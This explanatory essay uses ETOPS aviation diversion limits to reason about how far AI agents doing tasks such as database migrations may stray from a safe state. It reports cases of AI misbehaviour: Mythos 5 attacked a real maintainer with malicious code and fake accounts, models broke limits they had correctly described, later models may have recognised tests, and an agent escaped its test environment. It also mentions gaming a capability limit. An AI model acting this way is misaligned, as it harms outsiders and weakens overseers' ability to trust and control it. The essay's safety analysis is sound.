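The retailer decides that it can go 30 minutes without taking orders, so the agent must never be more than 30 minutes from the safe state. Once the website has switched, going back means closing it to new orders, replaying the log into the old database, checking the result and reopening. The other steps take 10 minutes, which leaves 20 for the replay.

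If customers generate 2,000 log entries a second and the old database can replay 5,000 a second, it can replay 6 million entries in those 20 minutes. Customers take 50 minutes to generate that many, so the old database reaches the edge of the permitted range 50 minutes after the switch.

Heavy traffic has the same effect as a headwind. A sale that raises traffic to 3,000 entries a second cuts the 50 minutes to 33. If the old server is also running at half speed, that falls to 17 minutes. The company should plan for the worst combination it considers credible, as airlines do with the critical fuel scenario. It should also recalculate the return time from the actual traffic.

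To let the agent work for longer, the company has to bring the fallback, its old database, up to date. After 40 minutes, staff spend five minutes checking recent orders with a program the agent did not write. By then, returning to the old database would take 28 minutes. If the orders are correct, the old database replays the log while the new one keeps serving customers, and the return time falls again. The company could instead replay the log continuously and always be able to return in little more than 10 minutes. But if the agent's changes had made the website record orders wrongly, the errors would reach the old database before anyone had checked the orders.

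| Stage | Way back | Longest time to return | Check before going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | Stop the copy | 1 minute | The old database still runs at normal speed |
| After the switch | Replay the log into the old database | 30 minutes | Recent orders are correct and the log is complete |
| After deleting the old database | Restore a backup, then replay the log | More than 2 hours | None: the check must come before deletion |

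If the old database holds 4 terabytes, restoring it at 500 megabytes a second takes 2 hours 13 minutes, even before the replay. The backup therefore takes too long to restore to serve as an alternate. Deleting the old database resembles passing the point of no return on the way to an isolated airport. The company should allow it only when the new database is itself a safe state, perhaps after a month of normal work and a successful test of its own backups.

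Switching back also requires resources that the agent must not use up. These include the old servers, about 170 gigabytes of storage for a day's log (at one kilobyte per entry), and an engineer on duty who can make the switch without the agent's help. Some actions cannot be undone. Replaying a log cannot recall an email telling 10,000 customers that their orders are cancelled, so the plan should hold such messages until someone has checked them.

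### What would justify a longer limit?

At normal traffic, raising the limit from 30 minutes to 60 would let the agent work for 125 minutes between updates of the old database. Before agreeing, the company would want to know how often migrations have to return to the old database and how often the return works.

A company can directly test whether it can reverse a migration by rehearsing it on a copy, breaking something on purpose and going back. If 30 rehearsals all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300, the upper limit is about 1 percent. Boeing flew only eight three-hour diversions on one engine for the 777, but a company could run hundreds of rehearsals on spare computers. It would have to vary the data, the traffic and the fault, since repeating the same rehearsal 300 times provides little more evidence than running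 it once.

Suppose one migration in 50 needs a return, and one return in 100 fails. If these failures are independent, the company loses orders in 1 migration out of 5,000. If the agent's original mistake also makes the return fail in one case out of ten, the company loses orders in about 1 migration out of 460. As with engines, the shared cause matters more than the separate failures, and ordinary rehearsals may not reveal it because staff choose which faults to introduce.

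### Can a model build up a service record?

The FAA traditionally wanted 250,000 engine-hours before a first approval. A new fleet could take a year to accumulate that many, but 100,000 copies of a popular AI model running at once could do so in two and a half hours.

Operating hours are weaker evidence of reliability for an AI system than for an engine, though, because its failures can be harder to notice. An engine shutdown is obvious, but a data migration that drops one order in a million may look successful for a year. Copies of a model also share more of their faults than engines of the same design, which wear differently and receive separate maintenance. Every copy of a model starts out identical, so a confusing instruction that misleads one may mislead thousands on the same day.

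An agent can also damage its own fallback, unlike an aircraft crossing the Pacific, which cannot close the airport at Hilo. For example, an agent short of disk space might delete the backup. The retailer should therefore give the agent no permission to change the old database, the log or the backups after the switch. The return would then depend less on the agent's judgement, which a government test in July 2026 gave good reason not to rely on.

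### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several models a hacking exercise in which each had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that the models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

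Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent of its runs, compared with about 1 percent for the other models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported in its October follow-up that no real-world harm resulted.

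Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the model. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. They also asked it separately about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

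With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but even with 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. The researchers point out that such orders usually come in the main instructions, not a summary, so a clear rule at the start might work better.

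An AI agent can answer questions about its limits correctly and still break them, which is a serious problem for anyone who approves a plan by questioning the agent. For example, an agent could correctly say that it may not delete the old database, then delete it an hour later to finish the job. In 1985 the FAA required an airline to show, in flight or in a simulator, that its crew could cope with losing an engine. An AI agent should likewise have to show that it respects limits while doing the work.

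Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. In the database example, the check after 40 minutes should therefore not depend on the agent's own account of its progress.

A second model might not catch the mistake either. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, all the models they analysed, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, gave some invalid reasons for doubting it. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which real programmers also use. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have justified carrying on. Drexler's evaluators would need to differ enough not to share such errors, and using models from different companies may not ensure that.

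These experiments all involved hacking exercises, and the researchers do not claim that the results apply to other work. A database migration gives an agent no obvious reason to attack anyone, but it offers shortcuts that could make the migration impossible to reverse. An agent under pressure to finish might reason about those shortcuts in a similar way.

### When a low failure rate is hard to trust

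The researchers then put eight models through 100 different simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
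| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

EASA normally asks for half as much service experience from an engine derived from an existing design, because the older engine's record gives some information about the new one. The rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of 200, which gives little support for a similar reduction when a developer updates a model. An approval should probably lapse with each new version until that version passes the same tests.

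The low rates do not necessarily mean that the later models are safer. The newer Anthropic models often noted in their written reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits, though Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the later models had improved or had recognised the test. Engine tests do not have this problem, because an engine runs the same way whether or not FAA staff are watching. It was a weakness of United's 90 trial flights with the 777, because airline staff may act differently when they are watched.

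GPT-5.5's zero may also reflect the difficulty of the target, because when the model did not attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, not harm or the limits of the task. GPT-6 Astra's high figure is uncertain too, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might act differently when it believes they are real.

More staged tests would not fully solve this problem, so records from ordinary work become more valuable. This is a reason to prefer the FAA's original approach, which allowed a short limit first and extended it after real service, over early ETOPS, which relied on tests before service. An agent could do real migrations under a 30-minute limit while the company counted the returns. However, its developer may replace the model before the record is long enough to justify extending the limit.

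### What does a 27-hour time horizon mean?

The best-known measure of what agents can do also uses time, but it has little in common with a diversion limit. METR, an American research organisation, times human experts as they complete a set of mostly software tasks, and uses those times as the lengths of the tasks. It then fits a curve to each AI model's success rate as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate.

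The FAA wanted a year of 120-minute service before it would allow 180 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public AI models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow about tenfold in a year.

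An AI agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works or how far it is from a safe state. An agent might never be more than five minutes from a safe state during a 27-hour task, but it could delete a company's records during a one-minute task. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't by itself justify a longer return time.

Engines and AI agents also have very different success rates. An engine with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours has a 99.994 percent chance of running for three hours. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon failed at a constant rate, it could work for only about 23 minutes at 99 percent reliability and just over two minutes at 99.9 percent.

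Real agents don't fail at a constant rate. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is therefore a crude guide to whether an agent can do a task. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

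These rules suggest approving particular kinds of work by AI systems instead of every task below a certain length. The FAA similarly allows diversion limits beyond 240 minutes only between named pairs of cities.

An agent that fails half the time can still be usable, because a failed task is closer to an engine shutdown than to a crash. But the fallback becomes much more important. If half of all migrations needed a return and the company would accept lost orders in only one migration out of 100,000, no more than one return in 50,000 could fail. To show that, the company would need about 150,000 varied rehearsals without a failure.

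The horizons are uncertain. METR treats the human completion times as exact, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

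Benchmark results may also be a poor guide to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reported that benchmark-based estimates at 80 percent success were 33 times the figure for work inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure for work inside Google. Naam was arguing that forecasts of AI progress are exaggerated, and the companies may define tasks differently from METR. Still, a retailer deciding how much to trust an agent should give more weight to results from similar migrations than to a general benchmark.

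### Limits tied to safeguards

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed overall limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and AI developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

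OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence resembles the way regulators raised the ETOPS limit from 60 minutes to 120 and then 180, though OpenAI does not make this comparison. Each ETOPS limit came with a number, an authority that checked the evidence and a way to withdraw approval. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. OpenAI does suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the ETOPS approach than a limit on intelligence alone, because it depends on whether a protection still works.

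OpenAI favours measuring progress toward the thresholds with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This is more like measuring an engine's thrust than its shutdown rate. Capability matters because a stronger model can do more damage when it goes wrong. But in AISI's simulations, attempted attacks rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent across three successive OpenAI models and fell sharply in the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5. Even allowing for the doubts about those tests, a single capability score would probably have been a poor guide to how the models behaved.

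A single score may also be easy to game. A developer close to a perplexity limit might, for example, use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, to make its model more capable without improving its text prediction. Shutdown counts similarly leave out cases where crews throttle a failing engine back to idle, and regulators catch some of these by collecting reports of other losses of thrust. AI developers could likewise report several measures, including how often agents exceed their permissions and how often attempts to return to the safe state fail.

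OpenAI wants the limits to apply to every leading developer so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Constantin reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and that OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Because AI developers compete, each stands to gain or lose commercially from the measure the industry adopts, as Boeing and McDonnell Douglas did from the diversion limit. Uneven rules are still a reasonable concern, because a developer bound by a strict limit could point to a rival's looser one, as Eastern Air Lines pointed to ICAO's 90 minutes.
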